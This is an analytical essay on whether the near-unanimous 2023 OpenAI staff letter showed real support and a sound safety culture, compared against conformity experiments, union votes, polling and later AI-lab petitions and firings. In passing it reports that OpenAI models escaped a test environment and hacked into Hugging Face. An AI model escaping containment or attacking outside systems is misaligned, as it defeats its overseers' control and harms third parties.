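Even in a secret ballot, employees who feared for the company or their equity would still have voted for Altman's return, so a vote on that alone would have provided little evidence about trust or culture. Testing those claims would have required separate questions. Suppose the staff had also voted on whether they could raise a serious safety concern without harming their careers, and 97% had said yes. If that result was 30% likely at a lab with a sound culture and 1% likely at one without, it would have raised the probability that the culture was sound from 50% to about 97%.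 But employees would have had to believe that the ballot was secret, which is difficult when a company runs the vote itself and reports the results for a safety group of only about 30 people.

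## Public support and private opinion measured elsewhere

The number of doubters who could be among the 747 signers depends on how often people with doubts sign anyway. Nobody measured that rate at OpenAI, but researchers have compared what people did in front of others with what they did or thought in private in a few other settings. Their results suggest which rates are plausible.

### Experiments on agreeing in public

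The psychologist Solomon Asch ran the best-known experiments on public agreement and private opinion. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes groups of seven to nine male college students who took turns saying aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. All but one of the students were working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they gave the same wrong answer. The real subject sat near the end of the row, so he heard that answer from almost everyone else before his turn. The wrong lines were off by at least three quarters of an inch, and people judging without group pressure made mistakes less than 1% of the time.

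Under pressure, the 123 subjects gave the group's wrong answer 36.8% of the time. About a quarter of them never gave in, while some others went along almost every time. People often cite this result to show that a group can make anyone say anything, but the subjects who never gave in are evidence against that.

The size of the group mattered less than one might expect. A single opponent produced errors on 3.6% of the rounds, two on 13.6% and three on 31.8%, but groups of up to 15 did little more than groups of three. If the same is true of petitions, an employee in a house full of colleagues on Sunday night already felt most of the social pressure she was ever going to feel, and it made little difference to her whether the list had 505 names or 700. (The size of the list could still matter for another reason, which is that a longer list made signing safer.)

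In Asch's experiments, subjects made only a quarter as many errors when one ally in the room gave correct answers. Even an ally who was wrong helped, as long as he disagreed with the group. When he picked a line that was further off than the group's choice, the subjects' errors fell to 9%. In another version, the ally answered correctly for six rounds and then joined the majority, and the subjects immediately began making about as many errors as people who had never had an ally. Errors rose less when the ally left the room for a supposed appointment with the dean.

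Something similar happened at OpenAI. An employee who thought the board might have a point had one very senior ally inside the company, Sutskever, but by about 5 a.m. on Monday he had apologized and signed the letter. Leike and Aschenbrenner did not sign, but they also wanted the directors to go. As far as the public record shows, no senior employee openly defended Altman's firing that Monday. Early in the day, a doubter could see that hundreds of colleagues had not yet signed. That may have been some comfort, but much less than hearing a colleague speak up.

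In another version of the experiment, fourteen students each arrived "late" and, on that pretext, wrote their answers down while the rest of the group answered aloud. They made errors on 12.5% of the rounds, about a third of the rate for people who had to speak, so most of the conformity disappeared when the group could not hear the answer. The sample was small, though, and the answers were not fully private, since all but one of the students assumed that the experimenter would compare them with the group's.

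Some of the remaining errors may have been honest. In interviews afterwards, some subjects said they had decided that the group must be right and their own eyes wrong. Others said they had suspected the group was mistaken but went along anyway, and only these subjects were hiding an opinion. Like the first kind of subject, an OpenAI employee who knew little about the firing could reasonably have taken the signatures of hundreds of well-informed colleagues as evidence that Altman should come back. Her signature would then be sincere, but it would add nothing to what those colleagues already knew.

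Asch also reports that all the subjects who gave in underestimated how often they had done so. So if signers of the OpenAI letter do not mention pressure when they explain themselves years later, they may have felt none, or they may not have noticed it.

If doubters at OpenAI signed at the same rate as these students gave in, 36.8%, and 99% of supporters signed, the count would imply about 25 doubters in the company, or 3% of the staff. This estimate is probably too low. The students risked an awkward half hour, mostly among people whose opinion of them had no further consequences, whereas an OpenAI employee would go on working with the other signers, perhaps under Altman. The line question also had an obvious right answer, and it is harder to hold out when the question is difficult. On the other hand, the students had to answer on every round, while an employee could put off signing for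 hours without telling anyone that she objected.

### Union cards and secret ballots

American labor law provides a comparison from real workplaces. A union that wants to represent a group of workers asks them to sign authorization cards. If at least 30% sign, it can request a secret ballot from the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that oversees such votes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Labor Relations Act (NLRA)* (2013). Many workers therefore state their position twice, first to an organizer or a colleague and later in a secret ballot.

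In 1962 the chairman of the National Labor Relations Board presented figures on how well union authorization cards predicted the votes in union elections. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cited them in *National Labor Relations Board v. S. S. Logan Packing Company* (1967).

| Share of workers who had signed cards | Share of elections the union won |
|---|---|
| 30% to 50% | 19% |
| 50% to 70% | 48% |
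| More than 70% | 74% |

Unions with signed cards from a modest majority of workers lost slightly more elections than they won, and even those with cards from more than 70% lost about a quarter. These are shares of elections rather than votes. A union with cards from 60% of workers loses its majority if a sixth of the signers change sides and nobody else joins. The November 2023 letter had a much larger majority, and nearly half its signers would have had to vote the other way for it to lose that majority.

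The judges wrote that it would be hard to imagine "a more unreliable method of ascertaining the real wishes of employees" than cards, except perhaps an employer's request for a show of hands. They pointed out that people dislike refusing someone who asks for a signature, and that some will sign a petition and later sign the opposing one. Workers usually sign cards before they have heard any counterargument, and few of those who regret signing ask for their card back.

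Most of this applies to OpenAI, where staff had heard almost nothing from the directors when they signed the letter. Anyone who had second thoughts on Monday afternoon would have had to remove their name from a document the whole company was watching.

At the West Virginia meat company in the case, 43 of 80 workers had signed cards, and four who had refused said in affidavits that organizers had threatened them with losing their jobs. The judges also reasoned that threats which failed on these four had probably worked on others. People make a similar inference about Aschenbrenner, that if he felt pressure and resisted it, others probably felt it and gave in. That inference is fair, but it doesn't show how many did.

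The Playskool toy company is an extreme example. From 1952 onwards, a furniture workers' union several times claimed majority support at Playskool's Chicago-area plants and offered cards as proof, according to the Seventh Circuit's *Playskool, Inc. v. Nat'l Labor Relations Bd* (1973). Each time the company insisted on a ballot and the union lost. In late 1968 it won 148 votes from 494 eligible workers, or 30%. However, the union had an interest in exaggerating its support, so it may not always have had cards from a majority.

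The Supreme Court was less critical of union authorization cards than the Fourth Circuit. In 1969 it accepted that a secret ballot was the better method, but allowed the labor board to rely on cards when an employer's misconduct had made a fair ballot impossible. Peck's *NLRB Election Law* (1977) describes that rule and reviews the most careful study of whether workers who sign cards actually want the union.

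### Insincere signers or changed minds

A union can lose a ballot even after a majority of workers sign cards supporting it. Some signers may never have wanted the union, or they may have changed their minds. To distinguish between these explanations, Getman, Goldberg and Herman (1976), in *Union Representation Elections*, followed 31 elections and interviewed more than 1,000 workers, asking them before the vote how they intended to vote and afterwards how they had voted.

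Of the workers who had signed cards, 72% voted for the union, while 79% of those who had not signed voted against it. Peck reports that the researchers concluded that a card was a reliable guide to what the worker wanted on the day of signing, and that refusing to sign generally meant opposition or uncertainty. On this view, most of the signers who did not vote for the union had wanted it when they signed and changed their minds later.

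The interviews offer some support for this. Goldberg, Getman and Brett (1981), replying to critics in an article also titled *Union Representation Elections*, reported that 90% of the workers had a firm voting intention by the first interview and that 87% of those workers voted that way. Unions tended to lose ground between the two interviews. In that period, 83% of the workers attended company meetings about the election, while 36% attended the union's. The researchers found no evidence that what the companies said in their campaigns had influenced the workers who switched to voting against the union, though they allowed that an employer's open opposition might sway some people.

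Peck was not fully convinced. The first interviews took place an average of only 11 days before the vote, after much of the campaigning, so they could not show what workers had thought when they signed. The researchers had also deliberately picked companies that were likely to campaign hard, and perhaps unlawfully. Unions won only eight of the 31 elections, when they normally won about half. The 72% may therefore be lower than it would have been at an ordinary company. The ballots were also secret, so any study of this kind has to rely on what workers tell an interviewer about their own votes.

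If OpenAI's signers and non-signers had split in the same proportions in a secret ballot, about 543 of the 770 employees (70%) would have backed the letter's demands, a large majority but less than the 97% who signed.

This estimate could easily be too low or too high. If cards are reliable when workers sign them, most of the supporters the union had lost by the election changed their minds after signing. The letter's signers had very little time to change theirs before the board gave way, so far more than 72% of them might have backed it in a ballot that Monday night. But a worker who signs a union card is usually defying the employer, and in eight of the 31 elections, union supporters lost their jobs during the card drive. At OpenAI the managers had signed first, so doubters there had more reason to sign than doubters in a card drive.

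Union cards are also narrow evidence. They show that workers want a union to bargain for them, usually because they are unhappy with their pay or with how managers treat them. No court has had to consider whether signed cards prove that a union is honestly run, and few workers would know whether it is.

### When Canada replaced cards with votes

Several Canadian provinces have switched between certifying unions on cards alone and requiring a secret ballot every time. The Congressional Research Service summarizes the main studies of these changes.

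British Columbia is the most informative case because it changed its rules more than once. It introduced compulsory votes in 1984, went back to cards in 1993, and restored votes in 2001. Chris Riddell examined 6,550 attempts to organize private-sector workers there between 1978 and 1998. The unions' success rate fell from 93.1% to 74.5% when votes became compulsory, and rose by about the same amount when cards returned. That recovery makes it unlikely that the fall was due to a steady decline in the popularity of unions.

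The true effect may have been even larger. Unions made about half as many attempts while votes were compulsory, presumably because they avoided workplaces where they expected to lose. The remaining drives would therefore have been stronger on average than earlier ones, yet they succeeded less often.

The other studies found smaller differences. Susan Johnson compared nine provinces between 1978 and 1996 and found that the success rate was nine percentage points higher when unions could be certified on signed cards instead of a vote. Sara Slinn studied 3,564 applications in Ontario, which made votes compulsory in 1995, and found that the success rate fell from 72.7% to 64.3%. Ontario normally holds the vote within five working days of the application, so employers have little time to campaign before it.

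The difference reflects employers' behavior as well as privacy. Even a short delay between card and vote gives a company time to argue against the union, promise improvements or frighten people. An American study examined 294 drives in which the union could win recognition through cards, without a ballot. Unions succeeded in 78.2% of the drives where the employer had also promised to stay neutral, and in 62.5% of those where it had not. Support was counted the same way in both groups, yet the gap was almost 16 points, close to the one in British Columbia. Employers who promise neutrality may have been easier to organize anyway, so the promise probably accounts for only part of the gap. Even so, the Canadian figures clearly reflect more than the number of people who sign what they do not believe.

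Workers report little pressure to sign union cards. In a 2005 survey of 430 people who had been through an organizing campaign, 22% said management had put a great deal of pressure on them and 6% said the union had. Of those who signed a card in front of an organizer, 5% said the organizer's presence had made them feel pressure to sign. A labor group commissioned the survey and would have welcomed these answers. People may also fail to notice the pressure they give in to, as Asch's subjects did.

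Taken at face value, the Canadian studies suggest that switching to a secret vote changed the result of somewhere between one in twelve and one in five union drives. Some of those drives must have been close. In British Columbia in the 1990s, a union could win without a vote by collecting cards from only 55% of the workers, so losing a few supporters in a secret vote could reverse a result near that threshold. Nothing in these studies suggests that a vote would often overturn a count of 97%.

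### Surveys on Vladimir Putin's popularity

Pollsters face the same difficulty in countries where criticizing the leader can be dangerous. In early 2015, more than four fifths of Russians told pollsters they approved of Vladimir Putin, and many outsiders assumed some were lying out of fear.

The political scientists Timothy Frye, Scott Gehlbach, Kyle Marquardt and Ora John Reuter tested this in *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (2017) with a list experiment, a survey method that measures support for a risky opinion without requiring anyone to reveal their own. The researchers divide respondents into two groups at random. One group sees a short list of political figures, and each person says how many they support, but not which ones. The other group does the same with Putin added to the list, so an answer of "two" doesn't reveal whether he is one of them. If the first group supports 1.2 names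 on average and the second 2.0, the difference of 0.8 must be due to Putin, which puts his support at about 80%.

Their actual estimate was also about 80%, within ten percentage points of what people had said when asked directly. Some Russians probably were hiding their opinions, but most of the apparent support was real. Almost any theory of social pressure would predict a great deal of concealment in Russia in 2015, so this result is evidence against dismissing a show of support just because people were under pressure.

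In *Is Putin's Popularity (Still) Real?* (2023), the same four researchers reported newer list experiments in which support for Putin came out well below the direct answers. But they had become more careful, and warned against attributing the whole gap to fear. People tend to count less carefully when a list is longer, which lowers the estimate for whatever the researchers have added to it, however harmless. The method can therefore make a leader look less popular than he is. It also protects people imperfectly, because someone who supports nobody on the list has to answer "zero", which reveals that they do not support Putin.

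A list experiment would have worked badly at OpenAI because the company had too few employees. If all 770 had taken part, half with each list, and their answers had typically varied by about one name, the estimate would have had a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points. An estimate for the 30 or so people who worked on long-term safety would have been useless, with a margin of about 72 points.

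The Russian case also shows that support can be sincere without being informed. By 2015 the Russian state controlled the main television channels, and many people who honestly approved of Putin had heard little of the case against him. OpenAI's employees, who had not seen Sutskever's memo, could likewise have supported Altman sincerely without knowing the main accusations. Even a genuine approval rating of 80% would not prove that a Russian official could safely report a superior's misconduct.

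### Uber and Market Basket

Staff at two American companies have campaigned to bring back a departed chief executive, and both campaigns resemble the November 2023 letter more closely than any experiment does.

Travis Kalanick, a co-founder of the ride-hailing company Uber, resigned as its chief executive on 20 June 2017 after several large investors demanded it. Within days, more than 1,000 employees signed a petition asking the board to give him back an operating role, but the board did not.

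The petition followed several months of misconduct allegations at Uber. In February, Susan Fowler, a former engineer, wrote publicly that when she reported a manager for propositioning her, the personnel department told her that he was a high performer and that it would not punish him for a first offense. A law firm then reviewed 215 staff complaints about harassment, discrimination and other misconduct, and by early June Uber had fired more than 20 people. After a second investigation, led by the former US attorney general Eric Holder, the board agreed to give some of Kalanick's duties to others. In 2019 Uber paid $4.4 million to settle a case with the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law. The agency had found reason to believe that Uber had tolerated a culture of sexual harassment and of retaliation against people who complained about it.

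Hundreds of people can therefore sincerely want a leader back at a company that handles complaints badly. The signers need not have been callous, since many had probably never made a complaint and knew Kalanick as the man who had built the business and made their shares valuable. In a large company, the people most harmed by a bad culture may be a small minority, and their colleagues may learn of the harm only when an investigation begins.

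But Uber is a weaker counterexample than it first appears. The company had more than 12,000 employees, not counting drivers, and about 8% of them supported the petition, so it does not show that a near-unanimous staff can be wrong about its company's culture. A defender of the OpenAI letter could argue that Uber employees could have rallied behind their leader and mostly did not, but that argument is not very strong either. Not signing does not mean opposing, and Uber's staff had no joint threat to make and no other company offering to hire them all.

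A staff petition also misses former employees, and people who have had bad experiences at a company are more likely to leave it. Fowler had left Uber before she published her account, so she could not have been counted among the employees who did not sign. OpenAI's 770 employees likewise did not include the researchers, some of them founders of Anthropic, who had already left over disagreements with its leaders.

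In 2014 Market Basket, a supermarket chain in New England, had 71 stores and about 25,000 workers. Two branches of the Demoulas family had fought over it for decades. That June, a board controlled by one branch fired the chief executive, Arthur T. Demoulas, who belonged to the other. In July, warehouse workers and truck drivers stopped deliveries, thousands of employees attended rallies, and customers stayed away. The company fired several of the organizers. By August the shelves were largely bare and many part-time workers had lost most of their hours. The protests ended late that month, when Arthur T. Demoulas and his allies agreed to buy out the rival branch for more than $1.5 billion.

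The Market Basket workers had no union, no offer from another employer and no equity worth millions. Some gave up wages for six weeks without knowing whether they would have a job afterward. Signing a shared document risks much less, so the protest is better evidence that people trusted Demoulas, the boss they wanted back. It also shows that a workforce can support its boss for good reasons. Demoulas was known for paying well by supermarket standards, sharing profits with staff and promoting from within, all of which employees could judge from their own experience.

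Even there, the support was limited evidence. His opponents on the board accused him of spending the company's money without proper approval and ignoring the directors' authority, and a cashier was in no position to know whether that was true. The walkouts showed that staff thought he treated them well, but had little bearing on whether he was candid with his board, which OpenAI's directors also complained about. The protest was also not entirely spontaneous. Long-serving managers did much of the organizing, as executives did at OpenAI, and it is unclear from the numbers how many part-timers went along reluctantly.

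Two cases cannot show how often mass support goes with a healthy culture, but they suggest that staff support a leader largely because of what they have seen, such as their pay, their prospects and how he treats them. How far their support reflects the company's handling of complaints depends on how many of them have made one.

### Applying the results to OpenAI

The union figures give two very different estimates of private support at OpenAI, depending on whether we apply the share of signers who were doubters or the share of doubters who signed. If 28% of the letter's signers would have deserted it in private, as 28% of card signers deserted the union, support falls to the 70% calculated above. But since 97% of the company signed, that would require about 92% of all doubters to have signed. The share was much lower in the elections that Getman's team followed. About 26% of those who later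 voted against the union must have signed cards if half the workers had signed, and about 45% if 70% had. At those rates, OpenAI would have had between 21 and 28 doubters in all.

The second method makes more sense in principle, because the number of insincere signers at a company depends on how many doubters work there. Its weakness is that doubters become more likely to sign as the list grows, and OpenAI's list grew until it included almost everyone. A reasonable guess is that between 70% and 97% of the staff would have backed the letter's demands in a secret ballot. Even the low end of that range is well above half, so the comparison is consistent with the claim that most staff supported the demands.

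OpenAI differs from other workplaces in ways that make the comparison less secure. Card drives usually last for weeks, which gives workers time to talk to their families, hear the other side and notice that a colleague they respect has refused. Most of OpenAI's staff signed within about seven hours, many of them overnight, so they had less time to think of objections, whether good or bad. The staff were also few enough that a missing name was easy to spot, whereas a warehouse worker at Market Basket could stay at home without many of the other 25,000 employees noticing.

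The OpenAI employees' high pay makes their signatures more believable in one way and less believable in another. A researcher who annoyed her managers could have found another well-paid job within days, so she had less to fear from refusing to sign than a meat packer whom an organizer threatened with dismissal if he didn't sign a union card. But she also stood to lose a million dollars if the letter failed, which gave her a financial reason to sign that he didn't have. None of the experiments or union studies involved stakes that large, so they can't show how such stakes affect what people are willing to sign.

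The studies are much less useful for judging the culture claim. Asch, the union researchers and the Russian pollsters all compared public and private answers to the same question, and none tested whether a sincere answer to one question reveals the truth about another. The Uber case comes closest to such a test, and there an outside review of 215 complaints, rather than the number of Kalanick's supporters, showed the company how badly it had handled them.

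## Later collective statements by AI lab employees

There is no known public statement since the OpenAI letter of November 2023 in which most of an AI lab's staff backed its leaders. Lab employees have signed many other letters, usually asking their employers or a government to be more careful. These are a closer comparison than union cards or supermarket walkouts because the signers work in the same industry as OpenAI's staff, and some of them also signed the 2023 letter. But they did not threaten to resign together, and they had no share sale at stake.

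### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's staff had the most obvious occasion for a second mass statement of support. In early 2026, defense officials demanded unrestricted use of the company's AI model, Claude. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*, they threatened to compel Anthropic under the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry for national defense. They also threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk, which could cost it sales to Pentagon suppliers. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei refused to let the military use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Officials applied the label on 4 March, and the next day Amodei (2026) announced in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that Anthropic would challenge it in court.

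Anthropic's employees do not appear to have published any collective statement backing Amodei, but employees of its rivals did. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reported that more than 30 people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a legal brief in support of Anthropic's lawsuit. They had little to gain from pleasing Amodei. The brief also went against their employers' commercial interest, since those companies were reportedly negotiating to take up the arrangement he had rejected, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Each signature is therefore more convincing than one from Anthropic's own staff would have been. But the brief concerned the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, and few of the signatories can have known how Anthropic treats an employee who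 raises a safety concern.

The lack of a letter from Anthropic's staff is only weak evidence that they disagreed with Amodei. Nobody had fired him, so they had no reinstatement to demand, and their support for him was unlikely to sway the Pentagon. They also had less money at risk than OpenAI's staff in 2023, if Amodei was right that the label left the vast majority of customers unaffected. Some may even have wanted him to concede less. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that researchers had complicated Anthropic's efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

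### Letters to the leaders of Google and OpenAI

Earlier letters from lab employees were mostly small and critical. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published the "Right to Warn" letter, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* They said that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns about AI risks, and they asked for protection from retaliation, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. Six of the 13 withheld their names. That September, more than 100 current and former employees of several labs urged California's governor to sign SB 1047, an AI safety bill that OpenAI opposed, but he vetoed it. In 2025, former OpenAI researchers were among those who signed an open letter against the company's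 plan to restructure, Fortune reported. All three groups included former employees, so their numbers can't be used to calculate what share of any lab's workforce signed.

The Pentagon dispute led to a larger collective statement. On 27 February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI were signing an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". They accused the Pentagon of trying to make each company fear that the other would give in, so that both would accept what Anthropic had refused. That strategy, they wrote, "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026)). They asked the two companies' leaders to stand together and keep refusing to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight.

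Lee (2026) counted 176 signers from Google and 47 from OpenAI that Friday. By the following Monday morning, there were 691 from Google and 96 from OpenAI, according to The New American's *Tech Workers Push Back Against DOD Demands for AI*. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees that month, so about 2% of them had signed. Google had about 187,000, so about 0.4% had signed, but most Google employees do not work on AI. The total number of signers later reached nearly a thousand.

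The signers put pressure on companies that were still negotiating, but did not openly oppose their management. They wrote as though their leaders were already refusing the Pentagon, which allowed the leaders to agree without embarrassment. More than 100 Google AI employees separately wrote to Dean to ask for the same limits on Gemini, Google's AI model, according to The Decoder, which cited *The New York Times*. Groups of workers at Amazon, Google and Microsoft published their own letter.

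Google signed a deal with the Pentagon anyway. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner, a researcher who has since resigned, describes having lunch with Dean, proposing a framework that nobody evaluated, and messaging the chief executive directly after others failed to respond. Senior managers had insisted that Google wouldn't cave. Turner is a disappointed campaigner and tells the story from his own side. Still, by his account he could object to very senior people, but his objections changed nothing. A sound safety culture requires managers to allow good objections and to act on them, and a petition is poor evidence that they act on them.

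### The "Pacing the Frontier" petition

The largest statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came on 28 July 2026. In it, employees of several labs asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The week before, OpenAI models had escaped from a test and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Huxiu's Chinese-language article *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) says this prompted the statement.

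By that evening the petition had 1,134 signers, according to a copy of the list saved in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The total later passed 1,290, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*. In October, Korbak and colleagues put the number of OpenAI signers at 394.

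The share of OpenAI's staff who signed is uncertain. It was just under 9% if the company still had the 4,500 employees reported in March, but OpenAI was hiring quickly and reportedly aimed to have 8,000 by the end of the year. Andrew Trask used LinkedIn headcounts to estimate the share at 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind (quoted by thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). LinkedIn listed 10,473 employees for OpenAI, more than twice the March figure. If it overstated Anthropic's staff by the same factor, the true share there was about 23%. Trask's figure for Google DeepMind is probably a little too high, because some of the Google signers work in other parts of the company.

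In the table, Anthropic's and Google's petition counts are Trask's, and Meta's is from the first evening.

| Statement | Employer | Signers | Share of staff | Could signers stay anonymous? | Position of their own management |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 letter | OpenAI | 747 | 97% | Colleagues could see the names | Executives signed; the board was the target |
| "We Will Not Be Divided" | OpenAI | 96 | 2% | Yes | Negotiating with the Pentagon |
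| "We Will Not Be Divided" | Google | 691 | 0.4% | Yes | Negotiating with the Pentagon |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Anthropic | 546 | 10% to 23% | Yes | Endorsed it; chief executive signed |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | OpenAI | 394 | 9% or less | Yes | Endorsed it |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Google | 199 | about 2% of Google DeepMind | Yes | Silent at first |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Meta | 62 | well under 1% | Yes | Chief executive argued against such an approach |

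Anthropic's row is the most useful comparison with 2023. The chief executive and four other co-founders signed the petition, the company endorsed it, and the list of named signers was public, so employees who wanted to please their bosses could easily have done so by signing. Yet at least three quarters of the staff did not sign. Approval from the top and a public list are therefore not enough to produce a near-unanimous statement. Something else must have contributed to the 2023 letter, and the obvious candidates are the joint threat, the money, the fear that the company would collapse, and a real wish to have Altman back.

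The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI's staff in 2023 were deciding where they would work the following week, while Anthropic's staff could ignore the petition without consequence. Some Anthropic staff may not have heard of it in time, and thezvi thought the organizers had concentrated on senior people. Anthropic was also several times larger than OpenAI had been in 2023, so a missing name was harder to notice.

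### Anonymous signatures

Letting people sign anonymously protects those who don't sign as well as those who do. Unlike in November 2023, managers and colleagues can't tell whether someone missing from the list of named signers declined or signed anonymously, which removes much of the pressure to join in. The organizers of "We Will Not Be Divided" said that they had no connection with any AI company, and they checked signers' identities themselves, so employees did not have to trust their employer to keep their signature secret.

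The share of people who choose anonymity is also a rough measure of how risky signing feels. When February's "We Will Not Be Divided" had a little over 450 signers, about half had withheld their names, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*. On the first evening of "Pacing the Frontier", 267 of its 1,134 signers (24%) were anonymous. People were apparently more willing to sign publicly when their employers had endorsed what they were asking for. But the February letter criticized the Pentagon while it was threatening a company for defying it, and some signers were probably worried about the government, especially if they were in the US on a visa.

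Some signers used the freedom to be blunt. Leo Gao, the OpenAI alignment researcher whose name is missing from the 702-name copy of the 2023 letter, wrote under his own name that the world was "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Pachocki, who had resigned in protest at Altman's firing and was by then OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the same petition. So did Sutskever and Leike, who was at Anthropic. People who had disagreed about the board in 2023 evidently agreed on this, which is a reason not to treat the 2023 letter as a vote against caution.

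The organizers also got broad support by choosing their words carefully, which is often how a statement attracts many signers. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, complained that "emerging risks" could mean anything from today's security failures to machines replacing humanity. thezvi replied that the phrase was "maximally ambiguous on purpose" and defended it because a more explicit text would have attracted fewer signers.

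### Objecting to Greg Brockman's donations

A dispute over Brockman's political donations tests whether staff can challenge their own bosses more directly than petitions aimed at a government do. According to Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, he and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future. This political fund had been campaigning in the 2026 midterm elections against candidates who wanted stricter AI regulation. Some OpenAI researchers openly criticized it.

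At the end of September Brockman backed out of the second half of the pledge. Stan (2026) reported in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that Brockman had told staff he had no plans to give the money and had called the matter "so much of a distraction". Lovely (2026), drawing on messages from the company's internal chat, reported in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* that employees had forced him to retreat.

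If that is right, OpenAI's staff could tell one of the company's most powerful people that he was wrong, in front of their colleagues, and get much of what they wanted. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company has a lot of internal debate and considers this good. Researchers also claimed some credit for OpenAI's decisions to back a transparency bill in Illinois and, very late, an auditing bill in California.

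Pressure from staff may not fully explain Brockman's retreat. He faced intense criticism from outside the company too, and Curi's sources said that executives were adapting to a wider political backlash against AI. The retreat also cost him little relative to his wealth. Curi describes the employees who won these arguments as a small group of elite researchers, some with pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, whose departure would badly hurt the labs. A recruiter or junior engineer who objected to the same donation might have been treated very differently.

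### Jacob Coxon's colleagues

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and publicly attacked the company's safety practices. Several colleagues still at the company then endorsed his concerns, and Curi called their endorsement "a remarkable show of internal solidarity". Coxon had signed the petition "Pacing the Frontier" in July, as had Anthropic's chief executive, so his signature was no indication that he disapproved of Anthropic's own practices.

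The endorsements are much more direct evidence on the culture claim than any of the petitions. They were about safety at the endorsers' own company, and the endorsers had nothing obvious to gain and may have risked their careers. They also answer the common objection that public critics who have left a company may be bitter or out of date. However, "several" people are a tiny fraction of Anthropic's staff, and they were highly self-selected.

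Employees' endorsements of a departing critic are evidence both for and against Anthropic's culture, because the endorsers thought something was wrong with safety there but felt able to say so while it was paying them. A lab where nobody ever endorsed a departing critic might have better safety practices, or its employees might be more afraid to speak up. How Anthropic treated the endorsers afterwards would help show whether the company tolerates criticism or merely failed to prevent it.

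### The firing of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, the day after the first report of Brockman's retreat, news broke that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Jasmine Wang helped lead its work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken "the trust essential to our work". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI later said it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the details.

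The researchers gave different accounts of their firings. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an independent research organization that OpenAI had asked to examine the attack. He said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. OpenAI did not link the firings to METR or the attack when it spoke to Forlini.

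Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable by humans. According to Korbak and colleagues, he did this in discussion with directors and senior executives and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang had been given access to an executive's email account for recruiting, and says she asked IT to remove her access when she no longer needed it. IT did not, and she accidentally opened a sensitive message, which she reported to the executive within minutes. All three denied leaking information about OpenAI's Astra model to the press.

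These accounts are more credible because they are specific and OpenAI could rebut them if they were false. But the researchers know only what OpenAI told them, and the company may have evidence that it can't publish without revealing more confidential information. A lab also needs to control who sees its secrets. Aschenbrenner had defended himself in much the same way. The resemblance could mean that OpenAI uses confidentiality rules against troublesome safety staff, but it could also mean that safety researchers are more likely to break those rules because they often work with people outside the company.

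The claim of a chilling effect does not depend on who is right about the rules, because even a justified dismissal can frighten people if nobody explains it to them. Korbak and colleagues argue that if conduct that was normal in September is grounds for sudden dismissal in October, everyone who remains has to guess what is allowed. Wang wrote, in a post quoted by Forlini, that employees who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". But the three, like Toner in 2024, were outside the company when they described their former colleagues' fears, and they did not say how many people had expressed them.

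Their praise for OpenAI's openness before October is more reliable, because people who have just lost their jobs have little reason to flatter the company. It is better evidence of a fairly open culture, at least among safety staff, than anything in the November 2023 letter. It also suggests that such a culture can change quickly, so a favorable report from one month is weak evidence about the next.

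Another dismissal earlier in 2026 also produced conflicting accounts. OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT, KFGO reported, citing *The Wall Street Journal*. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". Outsiders cannot settle any of these disputes, but the fact that people who objected later lost their jobs can still affect whether other employees speak up.

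Wang urged employees to take a stand. The three ended their letter with the slogan from 2023, "OpenAI is nothing without its people." No staff petition on their behalf appears to have followed, although OpenAI's staff had rallied to Altman within a day in 2023. Their colleagues may have stayed silent because they believed the company, did not know whom to believe, or were afraid. Silence would be likely in each case, so we cannot infer the reason from it.

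### What a smaller petition can reveal

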